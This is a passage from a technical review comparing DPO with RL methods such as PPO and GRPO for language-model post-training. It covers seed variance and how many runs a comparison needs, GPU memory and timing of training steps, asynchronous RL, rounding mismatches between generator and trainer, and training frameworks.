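In both methods, the seed determines the order of the training data and the starting values of any new parameters. Full DPO training adds no new parameters, because the policy starts as a copy of an existing model. But many of the experiments below use LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, some of which start with random values. Even two runs with the same seed can produce slightly different models, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors.

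RL also samples completions, and their scores determine what the policy learns and therefore what it samples next, so chance differences early in training can grow. Suppose a policy uses a much better approach to one kind of problem in 1% of its answers, and RL samples eight answers to each of 20 such problems. The chance that none of the 160 answers uses the better approach is 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 20%. In about one run in five, the policy would therefore learn nothing about that approach from these problems, while in the other runs RL could reward it and make it more common in later samples. In offline DPO, every run trains on the same completions, only in a different order.

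Runs that diverge early can still converge later, once the runs that missed the better approach by chance reach it too. The theory explains why RL runs could end up further apart but doesn't predict by how much.

Reward model training also depends on the seed, so repeats that all reuse one reward model miss this source of variation. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models with the same listed settings led to policies that scored about a point apart.

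### How many runs a comparison needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of a method's score over repeated runs, and Δ the true gap between two methods. If a team runs each method n times and compares the averages, the difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the usual 5% level requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of observing one that large, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors wide, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

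n ≈ 2 · 2.8² · σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / Δ²

PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average in Ivison and colleagues' comparison. To detect that gap, a team would need 8 runs of each method if the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 0.5 points, and 32 if it is 1 point. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many runs. These counts assume σ is known. A team that has to estimate it from the same runs needs about one more run per method.

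Ivison and colleagues' results give a rough idea of σ even without repeated runs, because they cover five datasets. PPO's leads over DPO on these datasets had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If the true lead is the same on every dataset, σ for a single run is about 0.5/√2, or 0.36, and the average lead of 0.7 points is probably real. But five differences are too few to estimate σ precisely, and values from 0.2 to 1.0 would fit. If σ is 1.0, the average lead could easily be chance.

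σ can be much larger in small projects. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about RL training on one or a few GPUs, reports a σ of about 5 points. The same formula then gives 16 runs per method for a 5-point gap, 44 for a 3-point gap and 99 for a 2-point gap.

Few teams can afford this with large models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models to solve programming problems. One run with a 32-billion-parameter model took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, or roughly 11,000 GPU-hours. Comparing two such methods with 8 runs each would take about 180,000 GPU-hours. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduces another alignment method, says that repeating the training was too expensive. The researchers instead had each finished model answer the test questions three times.

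### Training noise and evaluation noise

Repeating only the test measures how much one finished model's score depends on the answers it happens to sample. It doesn't show how another training run would turn out. Verma warns against using the wrong standard deviation in the formula, such as the test's sampling error or the variation between checkpoints of a single run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of RL with random rewards, similarly notes that its 200 test questions are not 200 independent training seeds.

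A test with 100,000 questions could show almost beyond doubt that one PPO-trained model is better than one DPO-trained model. That would help a developer decide which of the two to release. But the test would still cover only one run of each method, so it couldn't show whether the difference came from the methods or from variation between runs.

Evaluation noise can be large too. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points with 36 questions and about 4.4 points with 500. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. Another checkpoint averaged 30.8% in one large evaluation and 23.1% in a later one, and Verma had not resolved the discrepancy.

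Reported seed variation usually includes some of this noise. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) tests a new way of choosing prompts for mathematics training. Its researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B twice with each of 84 combinations of settings, and the two scores differed by 0.90 points on average, which implies a σ of 0.80. Each score averages 16 sampled answers to each of 500 problems. Even if every answer were a coin toss, sampling the answers would contribute a standard deviation of only 0.56 points, so differences between the trained models must account for at least 0.57. (Independent sources of noise add up as squares.)

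### How much runs have varied

Several other papers repeated RL with three seeds. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards prompts whose completions all receive the same score. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *QLPO* (2026) repeated GRPO as a baseline for new methods. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained agents for machine learning development, and *DAGent* (2026) trained agents for research questions.

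Repeated runs of the other training methods are rarer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, used DPO with five seeds to train a model that turns another model's internal activations into text. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, repeated the supervised fine-tuning of a model that reasons in Greek.

| Study | Training | Runs | Standard deviation, in points |
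|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | RL on programming, 32B | 3 | 0.5 or less |
| Zheng and colleagues | RL on programming, 7B | 3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | DAPO on visual reasoning, 9B | 3 | 0.32 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | GRPO on mathematics, 1.5B and 7B | 3 | 0.46 and 0.44 |
| *QLPO* | GRPO, 3B and 7B | 3 | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* | GRPO on mathematics, 1.7B | 84 pairs | 0.80 |
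| *MLToolBench* | RL for an agent, 35B | 3 | 1.0 |
| *DAGent* | RL for agents, 8B | 3 | below 1.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | DPO, 4B | 5 | 1.0 and 0.9 (for the gain over fine-tuning) |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 4.4 |

Most of the RL figures are below 1 point, which is low given RL's reputation. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of σ. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true σ could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured value, so the 0.32 for DAPO is compatible with a σ of 2. The estimate from 84 pairs is much more precise, though it covers one small model family and one kind of task.

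The number of benchmarks also affects how much results appear to vary, because averaging over many smooths out the changes in each. Xiao and colleagues averaged over 14. Other measures can vary even when the average score is stable. In *QLPO*, the accuracy of GRPO-trained models varied by about 1% of its value between seeds, but the length of their answers varied by 12%. In one of Zheng and colleagues' settings, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for the overall success rate and 3.3 points for the share of wrong programs on hard problems.

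The largest figure in the table, 7.7 points, comes from a study that didn't use RL. Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed only the seed, which controls the random data order and starting values, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range was wider than any effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. Sampling can't explain it, because the models always chose the most likely token. In the worst run, the model left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

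DPO's figures of about 1 point are no lower than most of the RL figures. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, and Zhao and colleagues measured variation in DPO's improvement over the fine-tuned model, not in its final score. Still, these figures don't suggest that DPO is free of seed noise.

Most of the RL studies in the table also used programs to check the answers, and a learned reward model may add its own variation. Ackermann and colleagues, who used reward models, found a standard deviation of 2.7 points in PPO's win rate over three seeds. The lower figures may therefore understate how much results vary in RL on human preferences.

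Researchers who compare two RL methods sometimes give both the same seeds, hoping that shared random variation will cancel out. This worked in *The Illusion of Diversity*, where a new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points in the three paired runs of the smaller model. It did not work in Xiao and colleagues' study, where the paired gaps of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 varied more than either method's scores. Once two policies differ, the same seed no longer gives them the same completions. Pairing is even less useful for comparing PPO with offline DPO, because DPO samples no completions.

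### DPO and RL in the same experiment

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the most systematic comparison of DPO and RL across random seeds. The researchers trained three models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, and some then went through DPO, GRPO or both. The final stage used one of eleven mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, from 0% to 100% Democratic, and they ran each setup with three seeds.

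They scored each model by dividing the number of questions on which it chose the Democratic majority's answer by the number on which it agreed with either party's majority. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the table shows its typical standard deviation across seeds.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
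| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

Results varied less between runs with DPO straight after fine-tuning than with GRPO on all three models, though on Llama the difference was tiny. On Qwen and OLMo, GRPO's variation was three to five times as large. Liu and colleagues suggest GRPO's sampling as a possible cause. But when DPO followed GRPO, results varied most of all on Llama and OLMo. Another of their experiments may help explain this. In it, DPO on balanced data left a model's existing political leaning mostly in place, so if GRPO pushes different runs in different directions, DPO may preserve those differences.

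The task is very narrow. The models learned to answer multiple-choice questions with an option number, whereas a policy in ordinary preference training writes long answers. The training set covers only about 100 party questions, so a standard deviation of 0.023 corresponds to about two questions and 0.064 to about six. For each seed, all eleven mixtures started from the same earlier checkpoint, so they aren't eleven independent repeats. DPO's low variation may partly be a ceiling effect, because DPO pushed the scores closer to 0 or 1 than GRPO did, which left less room for scores to vary between seeds.

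The three-seed comparison by He and colleagues used human preferences, which is closer to ordinary preference training. The standard deviation of the win rate was lowest for DPO, at 0.5 points, and highest for PPO, at 3.0. If the two methods were equally variable, PPO's standard deviation would still be at least six times DPO's in about 3% of comparisons with three runs each. If these are the true standard deviations, a team would need about seven runs of each method to reliably detect DPO's 3.4-point lead over PPO in that test.

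No large study seems to have repeated PPO and offline DPO many times on the same preference data, so the general claim that RL results vary more rests on theory, small studies like these and practitioners' experience. Written accounts of that experience contain few numbers. For example, Ai2's documentation page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes reproductions of three DPO-trained models that roughly matched the originals. It warns that results "may vary slightly" with the seed but doesn't say by how much.

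### Sensitivity to settings

Experimenters also have to repeat runs to find settings that work. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's earlier work on summarisation, lists more than 20 details that implementers have to get right. One is to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same completion a different probability on each pass, which adds noise to both the KL penalty and PPO's ratios. Missing one detail can affect results far more than changing the seed. Before Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages in their experiments, PPO halved a model's success on programming problems.

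Good settings don't always carry over to a slightly different set-up. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, the best learning rate for the new method was 2 × 10⁻⁵. When the researchers doubled the rank of the LoRA matrices, and so their number of parameters, the best rate was one-eighth of that. The method's lead over ordinary GRPO also fell from 2.0 points to 0.5.

Some of that shift in the learning rate may be chance. With the larger matrices, the new method's scores at the five learning rates ranged only from 40.0% to 40.9% in single runs. Seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 would typically produce a wider range even if all five rates were equally good. Reliably identifying the best rate would have required several runs at each one, which multiplies the compute needed for tuning by the number of repeats.

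Choosing the best of many single runs also inflates the result. If five settings are equally good and σ is 0.8, the highest of five scores will be about 0.9 points above the true average. With 15 settings, it will be about 1.4 points above. A method that gets more tuning runs therefore gains an advantage that can be comparable to PPO's 0.7-point lead over DPO. Retraining the winning setting with new seeds removes this bias. Testing the same model on new questions doesn't, because a lucky run can produce a better model even when the setting is no better than the others. A developer who needs only one good model can therefore train several and keep the best.

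RL runs can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. During training of Verma's search agent, the reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In other runs, the training score lagged behind real improvement by 50 to 100 steps, so stopping a run because its score looked flat could have ended one that was improving. Experimenters therefore need to test regularly on separate questions during training and have enough computing time to let doubtful runs continue. DPO can need similar care, since Lanchantin and colleagues report sudden divergences.

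The sample-size formula handles occasional failures poorly because it describes the spread of scores with a single σ. If most runs succeed and a few collapse, the collapse rate matters more than σ and takes many runs to estimate. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calculates that an outcome which never occurs in eight runs could have a true probability of up to 37%. A team whose recipe has worked eight times in a row therefore can't rule out a failure rate of one in three.

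## Measurements of memory, time and engineering work

The cost of a single training run limits how thoroughly a team can compare methods, because repeating the run eight or more times multiplies that cost. An RL run usually costs more than a DPO run, but how much more depends heavily on the algorithm and the software.

### A memory budget for 8-billion-parameter models

A model in training needs about eight times as much memory as the same model in use. In a common set-up, each parameter takes 2 bytes for its working value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of its value and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. These add up to 16 bytes, or 128 GB for 8 billion parameters. A frozen model needs only the 2-byte values, or 16 GB.

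PPO trains the policy and the value model but runs the reward and reference models without training them, as Sheng, Wu and colleagues explain in *HybridFlow* (2024). The budget below also includes a separate copy of the policy for generating completions.

| GPU memory, in GB | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, in training | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Reference model | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Reward model | – | 16 | 16 |
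| Copy of the policy for generation | – | 16 | 16 |
| Value model, in training | – | – | 128 |
| Total | 144 | 176 | 304 |

These totals are for a setup in which every model has 8 billion parameters, training adjusts all of the policy's parameters, and everything stays in GPU memory. They exclude the generator's cache and the activations, the intermediate results that the trainer keeps for computing gradients. Even without these, DPO would need at least two 80 GB GPUs, GRPO three and PPO four.

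Most of PPO's extra memory goes to the value model. GRPO, which has no value model, needs only 22% more memory than DPO. If a program checks the answers in place of a reward model, and the KL penalty is also dropped, GRPO needs 144 GB, the same as ordinary DPO. A 70-billion-parameter value model would need 1,120 GB by itself. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives PPO's memory use as one reason for working with DPO-like methods instead.

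DPO can also do without the reference model during training. Developers run it over the dataset once beforehand and store two log-probabilities per pair, which takes about 2 MB for the 270,000 pairs of the Tülu 3 data. This lowers the total to 128 GB. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the saving in peak memory at 50%, but in this budget it is only 11% because the gradients and optimiser data take up most of the space. The saving would be 50% if the policy took up no more memory than the reference model. RL and online DPO can't compute these probabilities in advance because their completions are generated during training.

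The generator's cache can be larger than the models. While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every token so far. For Llama 3.1 8B, these take up about 0.13 MB per token, so sixteen completions of 32,768 tokens need about 69 GB, over four times the size of the model's weights.

Systems can reduce GPU memory use by moving data to main memory, which slows training, or by training fewer parameters. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model on four consumer GPUs with 96 GB in total, although the memory budget at that size would be 266 GB.

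### One RL step in hardware

Most RL systems run the policy in both a generation engine such as vLLM, which writes completions, and a trainer such as Megatron-LM, which computes gradients. Training libraries can also generate text, but slowly. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM generated 128-token completions 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library.

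Each step begins with the generation engine writing completions for a batch of prompts. A reward model server scores each completion, the reference model computes the completion's probabilities and, in PPO, the value model makes its predictions. The trainer turns these numbers into advantages, updates the policy and sends the new weights back to the generation engine. The trainer and the generation engine often divide the model among GPUs differently, so the system has to rearrange the weights during the transfer.

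Hu and colleagues timed these stages for PPO with Llama 2 models. The table shows the seconds they needed to process 1,024 prompts.

| Model | GPUs | Generation | Scoring | Training | Weight transfer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 263 | 33 | 171 | 4 | 471 |
| 13B | 32 | 372 | 30 | 197 | 10 | 609 |
| 34B | 32 | 721 | 326 | 444 | 35 | 1,526 |
| 70B | 32 | 2,253 | 323 | 1,801 | 112 | 4,489 |

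Generation took between 47% and 61% of the time. A reward model processes a finished completion in a single pass, so scoring took less than 10% except with the 34-billion-parameter model.

Training speed depended heavily on the choice of software. DeepSpeed-Chat, an older system, took 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as OpenRLHF on the same work, even after Hu and colleagues had tuned it. Sheng and colleagues then found that their own system, released as verl, was on average 3.3 times as fast as OpenRLHF, 3.7 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat and 12.5 times as fast as NeMo-Aligner, whose generation program lacked a cache. Much of the gain came from dividing the model differently for generation and training. To keep the comparison fair, they forced every completion to be exactly 1,024 tokens long, but this removed variation in length, one of the main sources of delay in real RL.

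Estimates of the time spent transferring weights vary even more. Sheng and colleagues put it at up to 36.4% of a step for a 70-billion-parameter model when generation and training run on different GPUs. Hu and colleagues report 2.5% for a model of that size. In small-scale RL training, Verma measured 0.019 seconds for 27 GB of weights, less than 0.2% of a step. Differences in the connections between GPUs probably explain part of this range. A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 GB of weights, which take at least 5.6 seconds to send over one 200-gigabit network link but only about 0.2 seconds over a 600 GB/s link inside a machine.

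### Why generation takes so long

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights, so a GPU that reads 2 TB per second needs at least 8 milliseconds per token. A 1,000-token answer takes at least 8 seconds and a 32,768-token answer at least 4.4 minutes. The trainer is faster because it can process all the tokens of a finished completion in parallel.

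Generation is efficient when a GPU works on a large batch, because each read of the weights can serve many completions. As the shorter completions finish, fewer share each read, but the read takes just as long. The last completion in a batch can therefore occupy a whole GPU while the other GPUs sit idle, and the trainer can't start until that completion is done.

A few long completions can take up much of the generation time in reinforcement learning. In *APRIL* (2025), more than half of the completions to problems from three datasets ended within a few thousand tokens, but some ran almost to the 32,768-token limit. *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed one batch from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. 99% of the completions finished within 30 seconds and the last took about 88, so the final 1% accounted for two thirds of the generation time. In *BatchGen* (2026), which used the much larger DeepSeek-R1,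 the last eight of 256 completions took 30% to 80% of the generation time.

Generation took a larger share of each step's time in these experiments than in Hu and colleagues' table. It took 58% to 71% in *EfficientRollout* and about 70% for a 14-billion-parameter model in *RollPacker* (2025), where training took 21% to 23% and scoring took the rest.

Adding GPUs speeds up training less than one would expect from these shares. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that generation takes 70% to 80% of training time, but that doubling the GPUs used for generation made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. If generation took 75% of the time and the extra GPUs had halved it, training would have been 1.6 times as fast. More GPUs can handle more completions, but they do little to speed up the slowest one, which everything else has to wait for.

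Other methods deal with the long completions directly. *BatchGen* spreads the last few completions over the idle GPUs and uses less precise arithmetic for them, which cut generation time by 5% to 10%. *TAILROLL* (2026) reduced the time for a whole RL step by 21% with an 8,000-token limit and by 22%, or over 11 minutes, with a 16,000-token limit.

Most of these measurements come from training on reasoning problems, where answers are long. When answers are short, training can take longer than generation. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarisation experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generation on one, so generation used about a seventh of the busy GPU time.

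### Shared and separate hardware

A developer with a fixed number of GPUs can use all of them for generation and then all of them for training, or can split them between the two tasks and run both at once. Splitting them saves time only if the tasks use the whole cluster inefficiently, because each task then runs on fewer GPUs. Suppose generation takes 60 seconds on the whole cluster and training takes 40. If generation gets 60% of the GPUs, training gets 40%, and both scale perfectly, each takes 100 seconds, so a step takes as long as before.

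*PlexRL* (2026) notes that training a very large model can require hundreds of GPUs, far more than generation can use efficiently, and that when the two stages share GPUs, all of them stay reserved until the last completion ends. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, sharing was fastest with 16 to 64 GPUs. With 128 GPUs and 13-billion-parameter models, the fastest layout put each model on separate GPUs, with 64 for the policy, 32 for the value model and 16 each for the reference and reward models.

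*Local Coordination for Efficient Small-Model RL on TPUs* (2026) found a similar pattern on Google's TPU chips. On school mathematics problems, separate hardware took 1.61 times as long as shared hardware with 8 chips, but 0.90 times as long with 128. On a task with long prompts and short answers, shared hardware was faster at every number of chips tested, because there was little generation to run alongside training. The paper recommends sharing hardware by default.

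Claims of much larger gains seem to rest on unusual workloads. Verma found that people often quote a speed-up of three to five times for separate hardware, but measured time savings of 25% to 50%. If neither task slows down, running generation and training at the same time takes as long as the slower of the two. A step with 70 seconds of generation and 30 of training would then take 70 seconds instead of 100. The largest possible speed-up is two times, when both tasks take equally long. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) came close to that limit with agents that write software. Training was about twice as fast on separate GPUs as on shared ones, where steps took 1,164 seconds.

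The best division of GPUs varies as well. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in most of their runs, whereas *OrchestrRL* (2026) used 32 for training and 40 for generation to train a model on mathematics problems. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score add another slow stage. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) found that with these models both layouts leave much of the hardware's capacity unused, because the amount of work in each stage keeps changing while the GPU allocation stays fixed.

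### Asynchronous RL

Running the generator and trainer on separate hardware brings little benefit if the generator has to wait for new weights before it starts the next batch. Asynchronous RL removes this wait by having the generator produce a new batch with its current weights while the trainer works on the previous batch. The trainer therefore always learns from completions from a slightly older policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the system also has to store a separate, stable copy of the weights for the generator. The memory budget above already includes this copy.

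Noukhovitch and colleagues tested asynchronous training with a reward model and online DPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot on completions that were one update old. This cut training time by 38%, and the win rate against human-written answers was 57.2% with or without the delay. Training a 1-billion-parameter model asynchronously on school mathematics problems took 129 minutes instead of 218, and the model was just as accurate. They describe these results as 38% and 68% faster, but the speed-ups are almost the same, at 1.62 and 1.69 times.

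The synchronous runs by Noukhovitch and colleagues were weak baselines. In the chatbot experiment, seven GPUs sat idle while one generated text, and then that one sat idle while the other seven trained. In the smaller experiments, the synchronous runs generated text with the slow Transformers library. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous systems would probably be faster than their own.

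They also measured how stale completions affect training with each loss, by making between 1 and 64 updates on each round of completions. Two updates gave almost the same results as one. With more, PPO and RLOO got much worse, and online DPO was the only method that still learned reasonably well with 64. Stale completions harmed larger policies less, but using a larger reward model made no difference.

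With a delay of one update, the generator still waits for the longest completion in each batch. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao et al., 2025) removed this wait too. Its generator runs continuously, and the trainer updates the policy whenever enough completions have arrived. When new weights arrive, the generator pauses, recomputes its cache and continues each unfinished completion with the new policy, so different versions of the policy may write different parts of one answer.

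To limit staleness, the system starts a new completion only if

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the number of completions started so far, including the new one, B is the number in a training batch, i is the number of updates made, and η is the maximum staleness. With η = 0, training is synchronous. With η = 4, the generator can run up to four batches ahead.

The table shows training hours on 128 to 384 GPUs. The two smaller models trained on mathematics problems and the others on programming problems. Programs checked the answers, so there was no reward model.

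| Model | verl, synchronous | AReaL, synchronous | AReaL, asynchronous | Speed-up over verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.3× |
| 7B | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.1× |
| 14B | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.0× |
| 32B | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.5× |

The paper's headline speed-up of 2.77 times is for AReaL over its own synchronous mode on the smallest model. Over verl, the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.3 times. Models trained asynchronously scored about the same as those trained synchronously, or slightly better.

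Those results depended on a change to PPO's objective. Suppose the old policy gave a token with a positive advantage a probability of 10%, and the current policy gives it 15%. The ratio of 1.5 is beyond the usual clipping limit of 1.2, so this token contributes no gradient in ordinary PPO. Fu and colleagues instead measure the clipping limit from the policy at the start of the current training step, so the token's probability can rise from 15% to 18%. A separate importance weight of 1.5 corrects for the token having been generated by the older policy.

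They tested the change with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Maximum staleness, in training steps | Ordinary PPO | Modified PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

With the modified objective, a limit of 8 lowered accuracy by about a point, and higher limits lowered it further. The 23.3% figure probably comes from a failed run, since ordinary PPO did better with even older completions. Each setting seems to have had only one run, so differences of a point mean little.

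Researchers have since tried to raise the limit. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures to a low effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a completion's importance weight. If 99 completions have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is only about 8.5. Their method lowers the learning rate when this number drops and uses a baseline designed for stale data. It remained stable with completions up to 128 updates old. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead tightens PPO's clipping limits as completions get older.

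Discarding the oldest completions is simpler, but a filter on total age would remove too many hard problems, because they tend to need long answers. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the generator writes a completion from the staleness that builds up while the finished completion waits for the trainer. Its method counts waiting time in full but discounts writing time if the policy has changed little on the text already written.

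*DORA* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality from limited staleness, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. Fresh completions were correct 58.9% of the time, and those one update old 55.6%. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared completions for equally difficult problems, but they measured difficulty by the share of correct completions, so the rates within each group had to be similar. The stale completions were also 47% longer, which supports the explanation that they came from harder problems. None of these results measures how well a policy learns from stale completions.

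### When the generator and the trainer disagree

The mismatch between the generation engine and the trainer, which makes even fresh completions slightly off-policy, comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, keeps 8 significant binary digits and can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258.

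*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) lists several such differences. The two programs may add numbers in a different order, use different low-level code for the same operation, or round at different points. Some generation engines also use less precise numbers to save time. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the log-probabilities that two programs with the same weights computed for the tokens of a sentence from Qwen3 8B, and found small discrepancies.

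Small differences between the token probabilities computed by the trainer and the generation engine add up over a long completion. If the log-probabilities differ by about 0.01 per token, in random directions, the probability of an 8,000-token completion typically differs by a factor of about 2.4. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) explains that this mismatch biases the policy gradient, as other off-policy data does, and that training optimises the weights for the trainer's arithmetic even though users get answers from a generation engine.

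Importance weights can correct for the bias. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the ratio due to numerical differences from the ratio due to policy updates, so that a system can treat them differently. Systems often limit the noise by capping the weights or ignoring tokens whose weights are extreme.

Another approach is to make the programs agree. FP16, a 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant bits instead of 8, so its rounding errors are an eighth of the size, though it covers a narrower range of numbers. Using it in both programs greatly reduces the mismatch. Developers can also make both programs perform exactly the same operations in the same order, a remedy included in the survey in *FP8-RL* (2026). Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, need extra care because a tiny rounding difference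 can send a token to a different sub-network. One remedy is to record the generator's choices and repeat them in the trainer. These methods also address the second consequence, which importance weights do not.

DPO avoids the problem if the same program computes the probabilities for both the policy and the reference model. Developers who store the reference probabilities in advance should therefore compute them with the trainer rather than a faster generation engine, because otherwise the log-ratios would not start at exactly zero.

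### What DPO needs

Offline DPO runs on stored preference pairs in an ordinary training loop, much like supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the whole loss calculation in a few lines of code. Engineers have no generation engine, reward-model server or weight transfer to maintain.

Producing the pairs for DPO can take as much generation as an RL run. The 270,000 pairs in the Tülu 3 data contain 540,000 completions. An RL run produces 512,000 in 250 steps with 128 prompts per step and 16 completions per prompt, a batch size that Fu and colleagues describe as typical. But a team can generate the DPO pairs once and reuse them in every run, while each RL run needs new completions. If a team tries 20 combinations of settings, RL needs about 10 million completions and DPO still needs 540,000. Generating completions in advance is also more efficient, because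 a GPU that finishes one prompt can start on the next without waiting for a trainer.

Human judgements can cost more than the computation. RL with a newly trained reward model does not avoid this expense, because it needs the same kind of preference pairs as DPO. RL avoids it only when a developer can reuse a suitable existing reward model or check answers with a program. DPO can sometimes avoid it too, through delta learning, which needs no judge. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the chosen completions came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

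Semi-online DPO, which often performs about as well as fully online training, falls between the two. It needs a generator and a source of labels, but can run them as separate jobs between updates to the generator's weights.

### Frameworks and managed services

Open software now handles much of the coordination that early RL teams had to program themselves. With verl, a developer can write PPO's main loop in eight lines, and Sheng and colleagues needed five more for a variant with a separate safety model. These short programs rely on about 12,000 lines of framework code. The framework can also search for the fastest way to assign models to GPUs, and this search took at most half an hour in their tests.

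In April 2025, *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) listed nine open frameworks, including OpenRLHF, verl and TRL, some of which support both PPO and DPO. Many popular tools use Ray, a library for distributed computing, to pass data between the trainer and vLLM. Later systems research often built on verl, including the experiments in *RollPacker*, *BatchGen* and *OrchestrRL*. Open software also supports asynchronous training. Fu and colleagues released the code for AReaL, and Noukhovitch and colleagues' method became part of open-instruct, the library behind Tülu 3.

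These frameworks help most with standard algorithms. According to *PlexRL*, many systems with shared hardware assume a fixed set of models and a fixed order of stages, and mix the algorithm's code with the code that runs the models. A team with an unusual method may therefore have to change the framework. Training agents that use tools takes more engineering, because the system also has to run the environments they act in. *MCP-Universe RL* raised generation from 147 to 410 tokens per second just by letting more agents work while others waited for an environment to start.

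Managed services also take over the hardware. In May 2025, OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model to developers, who supplied prompts and a grader while OpenAI ran the rest. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, which runs generation and gradient steps on the company's GPUs while customers write the training loop on an ordinary computer. Customers of such services do not have to place models on GPUs or transfer weights, but they still have to find a reward that suits the policy and pay for every failed or repeated run.

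## What model developers report about their choices

Open frameworks and managed services have made RL easier to run, and developers' technical reports show how far this has changed the way they train on preferences. Some of these reports cover models with millions of users, which few controlled experiments do. But a new model usually has new data and a new base model as well as a new training method, so its quality is weak evidence about the method alone.

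### From PPO to DPO

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, DPO did not exist and PPO was the obvious choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that PPO for the 175-billion-parameter model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). That was about 12 times the 4.9 petaflop/s-days used for instruction tuning, but only 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

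Meta collected over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on, so Meta gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning. Meta also started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, reasoning that a reward model that had less knowledge than the policy might favour made-up facts. Later experiments on drift and lineage are consistent with both decisions.

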